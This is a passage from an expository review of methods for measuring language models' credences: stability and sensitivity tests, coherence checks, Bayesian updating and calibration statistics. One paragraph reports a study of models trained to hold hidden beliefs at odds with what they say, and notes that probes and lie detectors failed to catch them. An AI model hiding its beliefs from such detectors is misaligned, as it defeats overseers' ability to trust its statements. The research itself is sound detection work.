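Asking for several estimates almost eliminated the framing gap but increased the error on the updating problems by half. A researcher who chose a method only for its resistance to framing would have preferred several estimates to a single one, and would have got less accurate probabilities on the updating problems. The short calculation was best on both tasks, but it can only be used when there is something to calculate, which rules out questions such as whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

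The Spearman–Brown formula does not apply to averages of this kind. The model writes its estimates one after another in a single response, and each can depend on those before it, so their errors need not cancel. Asking the model for weights also raised the errors and the framing gap by 2 to 4 points. When Jhang averaged the same weighted responses with and without their weights, both measures changed by less than 0.1 points, so the increase came almost entirely from the request for weights, not from their use in the average.

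A format can also have opposite effects on different models. In an earlier part of the study, Jhang told models how a situation had turned out and then asked for the probability of that outcome, which should be 100%. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one moved gpt-oss-120b's answers about 10 points further from 100% and Claude Sonnet 5.5's about 4 points closer. A correction for m estimated on one model could therefore make another model's scores worse.

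## Testing whether scores move when they should

A method that returns 0.7 for every proposition passes every rewording test. To catch it, a researcher has to change something that should affect the score, such as the answer or the evidence, and check whether the score changes.

### Confidence that ignores the answer

The usual statistics can miss this fault, as Xia and colleagues showed with a simulation. They created 100,000 imaginary questions, each with a random difficulty d between 0 and 1, and ten answers per question. Each answer was correct with probability 1 − d. Four imaginary methods then scored every answer:

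- The oracle returned 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones.
- The constant method returned 1 − d, so all ten answers to a question got the same score.
- The prior method returned 0.5 for everything.
- The random method returned 1 with probability 1 − d and otherwise 0, with a new draw for each answer.

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
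| Constant | 0.01 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Prior | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the confidence a method returns and the share of answers that are right at that level of confidence. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The constant method does well on both, although it uses no information about the answers. Its AUROC is high because right answers come mostly from easy questions and wrong answers mostly from hard ones. It would not help a doctor decide which of two diagnoses for the same patient to trust.

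Xia and colleagues therefore added two statistics. They sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. Stability is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the scores within the largest group, which is P-RB with reworded answers in place of reworded prompts. Sensitivity compares the largest group, L, with the smallest, S:

sensitivity = average over questions of | D(L, S) − D(L, L) |

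D(L, S) is the average absolute difference between the score of an answer in L and the score of an answer in S. D(L, L) is the same average for pairs within L, including each answer paired with itself. Suppose L contains three answers that name Fincher as the director of *Fight Club*, with scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, and S contains one that names Coppola, with a score of 0.3. Then D(L, S) is 0.53, D(L, L) is 0.04, and the sensitivity for this question is 0.49.

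Noise alone produces a sensitivity score above zero because taking absolute values keeps chance differences from cancelling, which is why the random method scored 0.18. A sensitivity score therefore means little unless stability is also high.

Across 11 real models and four sets of questions, stability was high for all ten methods, at 0.89 or more, but sensitivity was low. The table gives the range over the four sets for four of the methods. Its last two columns separate questions where the two groups of answers were equally correct from questions where one group was right and the other wrong.

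| Method | Stability | Sensitivity | Same correctness | One right, one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.98–1.00 | 0.03–0.08 | 0.084 | 0.089 |
| P(True) | 0.94–0.97 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.231 | 0.347 |
| SAPLMA | 0.89–0.95 | 0.10–0.23 | 0.170 | 0.270 |
| P(I know) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

SAPLMA is Azaria and Mitchell's probe, applied to the last token of the answer. The only other method to average more than 0.08 on any set was the probability of the answer's own tokens. Xia and colleagues suggest that methods are more sensitive when they use information from close to where the model produces the answer. But reading the last token can also make the score depend on how the answer is worded. For a question about lenses, SAPLMA gave 0.07 to "Concave lens" and 1.00 to "Concave".

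The figures for verbalized confidence are the most worrying, because they hardly rise when one answer is right and the other wrong. Some of the low sensitivity may be harmless, since a faithful method should give similar scores to two answers that are about equally plausible to the model. Also, if all ten answers agree, the largest and smallest groups are the same, so the formula gives zero however good the method is.

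High sensitivity doesn't guarantee quality either, because the formula ignores which answer gets the higher score. The lens question asked which type is thicker at the edges than in the middle. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model stated a confidence of 1.00 in "Convex", which is wrong, and 0.00 in both versions of the right answer. Verbalized confidence still scored a perfect 1.00 on both stability and sensitivity for this question. It also got both perfect scores when a Mistral model stated full confidence in three different answers to a question about a chess tournament, because the smallest group happened to contain a fourth answer, which got 0.00.

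P(I know) scores zero because, by definition, it takes only the question as input and so cannot change with the answer. This is not a fault, but it does make it a mistake to use P(I know) as a credence in a particular answer. That mistake is easy to make because P(I know) does well on the usual statistics. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, it had an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.82, much like the constant method in the simulation. It also had the best average rank when Xia and colleagues combined all their statistics.

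They left out sampling consistency because they compute their own statistics from repeated samples. They note that sampling consistency can have the same weakness, since two different answers that appear equally often get equal scores.

### Changing the evidence

Another way to test for movement is to keep the proposition the same and change what the model knows about it. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, did this with two small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. Each scenario described evidence, and the model had to judge which of three states the evidence pointed to. Dixon converted the probabilities of the possible responses into credences in the three states, using a correction fitted on other scenarios. The scenarios were artificial, so Dixon could calculate the right credences exactly.

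Paraphrasing rarely changed the estimates much. Across 24 scenarios, each run twice, the estimates stayed within a preset margin in 94% of runs for one model and in all runs for the other. When Dixon put the evidence before the definitions of the three states, those figures fell to 71% and 81%. The new order gave no information about which state was correct, so these shifts are errors of the kind that rewording tests are meant to detect.

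The estimates also moved when they should. Leaving out the evidence made them much less accurate. In 12 more scenarios, Dixon either added an irrelevant administrative sentence or replaced one piece of evidence with a contradictory one. In both models, the contradiction shifted the response probabilities about 3.6 times as far as the irrelevant sentence did. The estimate moved in the right direction in 23 of 24 runs for one model and in all 24 for the other.

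This was a fairly easy test of direction, because Dixon chose the replacement that would change the correct credences most. Removing the prior (the probability of each state before any evidence) had no clear effect, even though correct credences generally depend on the prior. The models may have neglected it, or the study may have been too small to detect the difference.

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tried a wider range of evidence on two older models. They took questions that came with a supporting passage and altered the passage in several ways. These are the average stated confidences on science questions:

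| Evidence supplied | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.851 | 0.925 |
| The supporting passage | 0.943 | 0.986 |
| About half of the passage | 0.928 | 0.948 |
| The passage plus sentences that contradict it | 0.945 | 0.977 |
| A conflicting passage | 0.827 | 0.875 |
| A passage from an unrelated question | 0.714 | 0.861 |

Good evidence raised confidence, as it should. Irrelevant evidence should have had no effect, but it lowered confidence more than conflicting evidence did. Adding contradictory sentences to the good passage made almost no difference.

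These numbers are hard to interpret because each is the model's confidence in whatever answer it gives, and the evidence can change the answer. Kim and colleagues illustrate the study with a question about how animal cells turn food into energy. Given a passage that correctly names mitochondria, the model answers "mitochondria" with a confidence of 0.9. Given one that names chloroplasts instead, it answers "chloroplasts" with a confidence of 0.8. The reported confidence falls by only 0.1, but the model's confidence in mitochondria falls from 0.9 to at most 0.2, since it is now 80% sure of chloroplasts.

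The same problem could explain why conflicting evidence raised GPT-3.5's confidence on school arithmetic from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. If the model adopted the wrong answer in the passage, its credence in the right answer may well have fallen, as the evidence warranted. Asking about one fixed claim, with and without the passage, would have avoided the ambiguity.

### Coherence checks

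Evidence tests like these check the direction of a change. Coherence checks are more precise and don't need an answer key. Credences in a claim and its negation should sum to 1, and a claim should never get a higher credence than one it entails. For example, every genus of birds belongs to a family, so if a genus contains more than 20 species, its family does too. A model that gives 0.7 to the claim about the genus and 0.5 to the claim about the family is incoherent, however many species each contains.

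Bets can be used to measure how incoherent a set of credences is. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.5 to no rain, and treats these as fair prices for bets that pay 1. It would pay 1.1 for both bets and get back 1, whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated the largest profit someone could guarantee by betting against models' forecasts about stock returns. The profit grew when the events had richer logical connections, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it about tenfold.

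#### A pattern shared with people

In an early study of this kind, Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models for the probabilities of 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. One of them is

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

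The models' sums showed the same pattern of errors as people's. Sums with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms averaged close to zero. Sums with one extra added term, like the one above, came out too high, and in people the error was about twice as large with two extra terms. Larger models made smaller errors, but none was fully coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths favour an explanation from research on human judgment, the Bayesian Sampler. It assumes that the subject has a coherent underlying probability θ, draws N mental samples from it, and combines them with a prior belief that pulls towards 0.5. If β is the strength of that prior, the average report is

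report = (N × θ + β) / (N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, the average report is 0.8θ + 0.1, where θ is the underlying probability. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.3 for A, 0.2 for "B and not A", and 0.5 for "A or B". These are coherent, since 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. The average reports are 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, which are incoherent, since 0.34 + 0.26 − 0.50 = 0.10. In the notation r = g(b) + m + e, the credences b are coherent and the reporting function g makes the scores incoherent. The data could not rule out a rival model in which random noise distorts the samples.

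The example also shows that the negation check is weak. The reports for A and "not A" are 0.34 and 0.66, which sum to 1, so the check doesn't detect the distortion. A method that returned 0.5 for everything would also pass the negation check and every entailment check, but the sum above would be 0.5 away from zero.

#### Current models

Recent frontier models usually pass the simple checks. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven of these models with a harder check based on the law of total probability. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to a news source being careful. It also assigns a probability of 0.9 to a report from that source being true if the source is careful, and 0.4 if it is careless. The model should then assign a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75 to the report being true. Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation and compared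 the direct answer with the calculated one.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had the smallest average gaps, at 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. The other models' gaps were larger, mostly on problems that described the evidence in words such as "usually" or required combining several claims.

Potash also asked some questions in three wordings. If a model's judgments are coherent but noisy, the gap should scatter around zero as the wording changes, whereas an incoherent judgment should produce a similar gap each time. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26 in log-odds, or about 6 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. After Potash removed the effect of wording, the persistent gap was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.11 for GLM, and GLM's was not clearly different from zero. Averaging over several wordings would therefore remove much of GLM's gap but little of Gemini's.

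How a researcher elicits the numbers matters too. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, also from 2026, tested token probabilities instead of stated ones, and the models often failed even on negation. Larger models were sometimes less consistent than smaller ones.

Another choice is whether to ask related questions in one conversation or in several. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tried both with questions about future events, and they treat coherence within one conversation as the weaker requirement. A model can meet it without having coherent credences, because if its earlier answer of 0.6 for an event is in the conversation, it can subtract that from 1 to get the probability that the event won't happen.

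#### Updating by Bayes' rule

Coherence also governs how far a credence should move when new evidence arrives. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply in terms of odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability of the evidence if it is false)

If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.5 and rates the evidence as three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, Bayes' theorem says the odds should go from 1 to 3, raising the probability to 0.75. A rise to 0.55 would be in the right direction but much too small. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues used token probabilities from separate conversations to measure the quantities in the theorem, and found that larger models followed it more closely. Filbry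 and colleagues found that models generally violated the theorem when they answered without reasoning first, but did far better when they could reason and run code.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways of having a model take in evidence. Some gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' assumptions about the world are wrong, since Bayes' rule applied to bad assumptions gives bad answers. A researcher who chose the most Bayesian method would therefore sometimes choose a less accurate one.

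### What incoherence implies about the method

A failed coherence check shows only that the credences are incoherent, that the elicitation method distorts them, or both. People do hold incoherent beliefs. In the conjunction fallacy, for example, they judge "A and B" to be more probable than A alone. An accurate method would return incoherent scores for such a person, and a method that always returned coherent scores would misreport their beliefs.

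Some philosophers would question whether a language model's credences have to be coherent. According to *Are language models rational?* (2024), requiring coherence makes sense only once someone has said what the model's credences are. Coherence is also a matter of degree. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that credences were rarely exactly coherent but generally needed only modest adjustments to become so.

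The pattern of failures can help locate their source. Gaps that disappear when a researcher averages over wordings, like much of GLM's, come from noise or from the wording. Zhu and Griffiths found errors that depend mainly on how many terms a sum contains, not on what the events are. A distortion in reporting is a good explanation for such errors, because it would affect all events alike. Most of the persistent incoherence that Potash found varied from item to item instead of leaning in one direction. A reporting function that added the same amount to every credence could not produce this variation, but one that pulled credences towards 0.5 might, because the size of the pull depends on the credence.

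Whether incoherence is a fault also depends on what the scores are for, and in a forecast it always is. Zhu and Griffiths cite a proof that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is closer to the truth. If the forecast is 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain, then 0.55 and 0.45 have a smaller total squared error whether it rains or not. Potash found that in all seven models, larger gaps between the direct and calculated answers went with larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this is automatic, since two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. In Gemini's most incoherent cases, the direct answer was usually further from the truth, but in Claude Haiku 5.5's, the calculated answer had the larger average error.

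A hospital that wants good forecasts should correct incoherent scores, for instance by rescaling them to sum to 1. But someone who wants to know what the model believes should keep the original numbers, because any set of scores will sum to 1 after rescaling, even scores unrelated to belief.

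## Calibration against questions with known answers

A coherent set of credences can still be badly wrong. Calibration tests compare scores with the facts. Of the answers scored 0.7, about 70% should be right. Psychologists have long accepted calibration as the common standard of validity for people's probability judgments (Budescu and Johnson, 2011, *A model-based approach for the analysis of the calibration of probability judgments*). Researchers now also apply it to language models.

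### Running the test

The researcher picks questions with settled answers, collects an answer and a confidence score for each, and grades the answers as right or wrong. A single answer can't show whether a score of 0.7 was appropriate, so the researcher sorts the answers into bins by score, such as 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.7 to 0.8, and compares the average score in each bin with the share of right answers. Plotting one against the other gives a calibration curve, which is a diagonal line for a perfectly calibrated method.

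Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (n_k / N) × | a_k − c_k |

Here n_k is the number of answers in bin k, N is the total number of answers, a_k is the share of answers in the bin that were right, and c_k is the average score in the bin. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of 90 or more for 123 answers. Its confidence in these answers averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of them were right, so the gap for this bin is 15.6 percentage points. Almost all of the model's answers were in this bin, so its ECE would be close to 15.6 points.

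Some benchmarks square the gaps before averaging and then take the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. Others report the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin. All these statistics are unreliable when bins hold few answers. When the same study buried the relevant evidence, GPT-5.6-sol's bin for 80 to 89 held three answers, one of them right, and its bin for 60 to 79 held two, both wrong. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) avoids near-empty bins by putting an equal number of answers in each.

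### Calibration without information

In the earlier simulation, a method that gave every answer the same score had an ECE of zero. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) point out in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* that any method can achieve this by always returning the model's overall accuracy. Researchers therefore use other statistics alongside ECE.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score r and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

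Brier score = average of (r − y)²

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the reported confidence, r, and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. An answer given with a confidence of 0.9 receives a penalty of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Someone who thinks an answer has a probability p of being right expects a penalty of p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which is lowest when r = p. The Brier score therefore rewards honest reports, while expected calibration error (ECE) does not.

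AUROC is the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged.

In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

- Calibration error is the sum over bins of (n_k / N) × (c_k − a_k)².
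- Resolution is the sum over bins of (n_k / N) × (a_k − a)², where a is the base rate, the share of all answers that are right.
- Uncertainty is a(1 − a), which depends only on the answers and not on the scores.

The split is exact if all scores within a bin are equal, and approximate otherwise. In the invented example below, a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. The constant method gives every answer a score of 0.4. The varied method gives 50 answers a score of 0.9, and 35 of those are right. It gives the other 50 a score of 0.2, and 5 of those are right.

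| | Constant method | Varied method |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Calibration error | 0.000 | 0.025 |
| Resolution | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Uncertainty | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Brier score | 0.240 | 0.175 |

The varied method looks worse by ECE, but it has the better Brier score because it separates right answers from wrong ones.

### A real case: 842 matched questions

Ghosh and colleagues found the same reversal in their Qwen models. They had predicted that sampling consistency would be the best calibrated of three methods, followed by probes and then verbalized confidence. The prediction failed on the full test data, where the three methods had nearly equal ECEs, between 0.036 and 0.043. But each method had scores for a different set of questions, so Ghosh and colleagues also compared the methods on the 842 questions that had scores from all three. The models had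 answered 28% of these correctly.

| Method | ECE, 15 bins | ECE, 10 bins | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling consistency | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Verbalized confidence had about half the expected calibration error (ECE) of sampling consistency, but also half the resolution. Sampling consistency was about 0.006 worse on calibration error and 0.032 better on resolution, so it had the better Brier score. Its higher ECE may come from using only ten samples per question, which allows few distinct scores and often produces extreme ones. ECE also depends on the number of bins. The probe is clearly worse calibrated than verbalized confidence with 15 bins and about equal with 10.

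Verbalized confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the base rate. Ghosh and colleagues converted the models' verbal labels to probabilities, then recalibrated these scores separately for each combination of model and question type. Recalibration replaces a score with the accuracy observed for answers with similar scores. If a model is right about 28% of the time whether it says "certain" or "mostly guessing", both labels end up near 0.28. In nine of the ten combinations, the recalibrated confidence never exceeded 0.50. The low ECE therefore reflects the recalibration more than the models' ability to judge their own answers.

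Even the resolution figures may be too high. Recalibrating each combination separately builds its overall accuracy into the scores, so some of the resolution may come only from differences in difficulty between combinations.

### Separating the belief from the report

Suppose that a method has both good calibration and good resolution. This still doesn't show that its scores are the subject's credences. Let h(b) be the share of claims that are true among those in which the subject has a credence of b. For a perfectly calibrated subject, h(b) = b. In the notation used earlier, the method reports g(b), ignoring method variance and noise for now. If a higher credence always produces a higher report, then all claims with the report r have the same credence, g⁻¹(r), where g⁻¹ is the inverse of g. The calibration curve is therefore

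P(true | report r) = h(g⁻¹(r))

The researcher sees only this combination of h and g. The curve is diagonal when g and h are the same function, so a perfectly calibrated method gives the frequency with which claims held at a given credence are true. This frequency equals the credence only if the subject is also calibrated.

Take a subject with a credence of 0.9 in each of many claims, 70% of which are true. One method reports 0.7 for them and another reports 0.9:

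| | Reports 0.7 | Reports 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Error in reading the credence | 0.2 | 0 |
| Calibration gap | 0 | 0.2 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.25 |

If a subject is overconfident, a method that reads its credences correctly will look overconfident, while a method that understates them can look perfectly calibrated and get a better Brier score. More questions would not help, because two different subjects can produce the same data. If 70% of the claims reported at 0.9 are true, the subject may be overconfident and the method accurate, or the subject may have a credence of 0.7 that the method exaggerates.

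To separate the two, a researcher needs independent evidence about h or g. Herrmann and Levinstein describe one option for probes, which is to establish a method on true beliefs and then use it to look for false ones. A capable model presumably has a credence near 1 that Paris is in France, so a faithful method should return a value near 1. But easy facts test the method only near the ends of the scale. The researcher would also have to assume that g is the same for easy facts as for the disputed or obscure claims that prompted the investigation.

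Recalibration removes the evidence altogether. It replaces each report with h(g⁻¹(r)), which makes almost any method look calibrated whatever the original g was.

### Noise that looks like overconfidence

Adding noise creates another problem. Suppose that a perfectly calibrated subject has a credence of 0.6 in 400 claims and 0.8 in another 400. The method returns the correct credence half of the time. The rest of the time it is 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low, equally often. These are the results a researcher would expect to see:

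| Report | Number of claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 300 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 300 | 73% |
| 1.0 | 100 | 80% |

The subject seems far too confident at the top of the scale and not confident enough at the bottom because noise produces a disproportionate share of the extreme reports. For example, when the subject reports a claim at 1.0, the underlying credence is always 0.8 and the noise is positive.

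For a calibrated subject and independent noise, the slope of the best straight line through such a curve is

slope = variance of the credences / (variance of the credences + variance of the noise)

In this example, the slope is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.02), or one third. The formula is the same as for the reliability of a single wording, with noise variance in place of wording variance. One way to check for noise is to average several independent reports for each claim and see whether the curve gets steeper. With four reports per claim, the slope in the example would rise to two thirds. If the curve did not change, noise would be a poor explanation for the shallow slope.

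Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, used noise to explain a contradiction in research on people. Calibration studies grouped judgments by the probability people reported and found overconfidence, while studies of how people revise their opinions grouped them by the objective probability and found underconfidence. Erev and colleagues reanalysed three studies and got both results from the same data. Their model, which adds random error to people's true judgments, reproduced both. Noise can cause underconfidence in the second analysis because the probability scale has ends. For example, if someone is certain that a claim is true, any error in their report must lower it.

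Harvey (1997) objected that those who attribute overconfidence to noise are using the word for a different phenomenon from the one psychologists set out to explain. Budescu and Johnson distinguish two senses of the word, judgments that are too extreme (too far from 0.5) and judgments that are too high. Noise readily makes judgments too extreme, but in the example above it doesn't make them too high on average, since the average report and the share of true claims are both 0.7.

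The distinction between random noise and systematic error matters for language models because many of them have systematic error. GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence was almost always above 90%, and on average it was about 15 points too high. Symmetric noise wouldn't raise the average, and capping noisy reports at 100% would lower it. Either the model is overconfident or it reports more confidence than it has, and the calibration curve can't show which.

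### Good scores without the subject's belief

In the cases discussed so far, the score has at least been a function of the subject's credence. A method can also do well on calibration, and often on resolution, by using something other than that credence.

#### Imitating a calibrated speaker

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems to state how confident it was in its answers. When they tested it on other kinds of arithmetic, its confidence remained moderately calibrated. They noted that a model could be calibrated because it imitates a calibrated person, without sharing that person's beliefs.

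Lin and colleagues replied that copying human confidence would not have worked because GPT-3's arithmetic is so unlike a person's. That is a good reply to the simplest version of the objection, but the model could have learned which types of problem it tends to get wrong. The training encouraged this, because the target confidence for each problem was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that even "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low target because most two-digit multiplications were hard for the model.

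"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" tested whether simple rules about which questions are hard could explain GPT-3's stated confidence. It compared GPT-3 with a simple statistical model that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. On multiplication and division, GPT-3's stated confidence had a clearly better Brier score (0.127 against 0.177). On questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime below 208, the scores were almost equal (0.290 and 0.297), though GPT-3 was better calibrated. So GPT-3 had probably learned more than those rules, but the results don't show that it was reporting a belief about each answer. Imitating calibration may be easier for current models, because their training text presumably includes published accuracy figures for earlier ones.

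#### Borrowing another model's probabilities

Shrivastava and colleagues took answers from one model and confidence from another. In 2023, GPT-4 did not give users access to its token probabilities, so they used those of Llama 2, a weaker open model. The borrowed number was Llama 2's probability for its own answer to the question, not for GPT-4's answer. The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, as an average AUROC over 12 sets of questions:

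| Model that answered | Its own stated confidence | Llama 2's probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Claude 1.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so Llama 2's probabilities help even though they don't contain GPT-4's credences. A mixture of 99.9% GPT-4's stated confidence and 0.1% Llama 2's probability did even better, with an AUROC of 0.69. GPT-4 had stated a confidence of 0.9 for half of its answers, and the small contribution from Llama 2 was enough to break those ties.

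These results concern the order of the scores, but a researcher could also recalibrate the borrowed probabilities to get a low expected calibration error (ECE). Probes can also transfer between models. Obeso and co-workers showed this in 2025 for entities in long answers, according to Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*.

#### Training a probe on the truth

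A probe uses the model's own activations, but training can still make its output differ from the model's credence. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare the probe to someone who forecasts stock prices by predicting the opposite of what an always-wrong uncle expects. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's beliefs, but they don't match those beliefs. Similarly, training on true and false statements rewards a probe for matching the labels even where the model is mistaken, which pushes g towards h.

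Training a probe without labels doesn't solve the problem. A method by Collin Burns and co-workers trains a probe on statements paired with their negations. It penalises the probe if its two outputs don't sum to 1, and adds the square of the smaller output to the penalty so that the probe can't return 0.5 for everything. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 have a penalty of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a penalty of 0.0001. The probe therefore learns to give extreme scores even when the model is unsure.

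A probe can also score well by using surface features that correlate with correct answers, such as length. To prevent this, Bhandari and colleagues added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained probes to detect whether that word was correct. Each answer appeared equally often with the correct word and the incorrect one, so no feature of the question or answer alone could help. On the trivia questions used for training, an ordinary probe for Google's Gemma 2 scored slightly higher than the balanced one, with an AUROC of 0.77 against 0.76. On PopQA, which the probes had not seen, the ordinary probe scored 0.54 and the balanced one 0.65. The balanced probes scored higher in five of six such comparisons across three models, though they also read the activations at a different token, which may explain some of the difference. They are still trained on whether answers are correct,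 rather than on whether the model believes them.

A probe's absolute score can depend on the format of the prompt. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied probes trained on plain text to statements in a chat format. The probes still separated true statements from false ones well, with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.99 in two models, but the scores as a whole had shifted. The paper therefore reports differences between scores rather than the scores themselves.

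Some researchers interpret probes' mistakes more hopefully. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on true and false statements and applied them to models' own answers. The probes' output did not always match the facts, but it helped predict whether the model would later retract an answer. If such probes read the model's belief, they should be wrong when the model is wrong, and these errors would lower their scores on a calibration test.

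The best evidence on this comes from models whose beliefs and statements differ. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) studied 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs, and used their written reasoning to confirm that they had them. Probes and a detector based on token probabilities worked well on models prompted to lie, but much worse on these. Only a judge that read the models' reasoning still did well, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that the reasoning made visible. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

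### When a forecast is all the user needs

A hospital that only wants to know which answers a doctor should check doesn't need to know whose belief a score reflects. Keeling and Street accept that any observable signal with calibrated probabilities is enough for purposes like this. But they argue that scientists usually want more, because scientists hope to train models that are honest about their own internal states.

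Calibration is useful to the hospital in its own right because it helps the hospital decide which answers to check. Suppose that checking an answer costs $10 and missing an error costs $100. If p is the probability that an answer is right, leaving it unchecked has an expected cost of $100 × (1 − p), so the hospital should check every answer with p below 0.9. A method with a high AUROC but poor calibration would put the riskiest answers first, but the hospital wouldn't know where to stop checking. If the method was calibrated but had no resolution, it would give every answer the same probability, and the hospital would check everything or nothing.

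The test can also help researchers studying belief, mainly by ruling out methods. If a model has learned some answers and is guessing at others, its credences should be somewhat higher for the answers it has learned. GPT-3.5's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.51, which is close to chance. Either the model's credences didn't separate the two groups, or its stated confidence was a poor guide to its credences.

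In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that verbalized confidence was usually better calibrated than token probabilities in ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, often with about half the expected calibration error. The token probabilities had been well calibrated after the initial training on text, but training on human ratings seems to have made them less so.

Progress since then has been uneven. In April 2025, the AI data company Scale reported results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. OpenAI's o1 model got 8% right with an average confidence of 93%. Its successor, o3, got 20% right with an average confidence of 55%. The calibration error, calculated from squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, was 83 points for o1 and 34 for o3.

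In 2026, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* found expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5 when models filled gaps in proofs. Errors at some confidence levels were much larger, up to 0.5 for GPT-5.2 and 0.75 for Gemini 3.1. But GPT-5.2 was off by less than 0.01 at the highest confidence level, which matters most to someone who plans to accept only its most confident answers. More accurate models were not always better calibrated. Gemini 3 was the second-best model at the task but had an ECE of 0.27, about twice that of Claude Opus 4.5, which got only 41% right.

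Not all models are overconfident. On the multiple-choice questions of *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently underconfident. It also had the best Brier score, 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Two models did better than the human tester. Newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

### Leaked answers, faulty grading and the choice of questions

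All these figures depend on the questions and the grading. A model may answer correctly because it memorised the questions and answers from its training data. If such a model were 98% confident about everything, it would look well calibrated on the benchmark and overconfident elsewhere. ConfidenceBench keeps its questions private partly for this reason. According to Scale Labs, Humanity's Last Exam keeps a private set of questions and has removed public ones whose answers people could find by searching.

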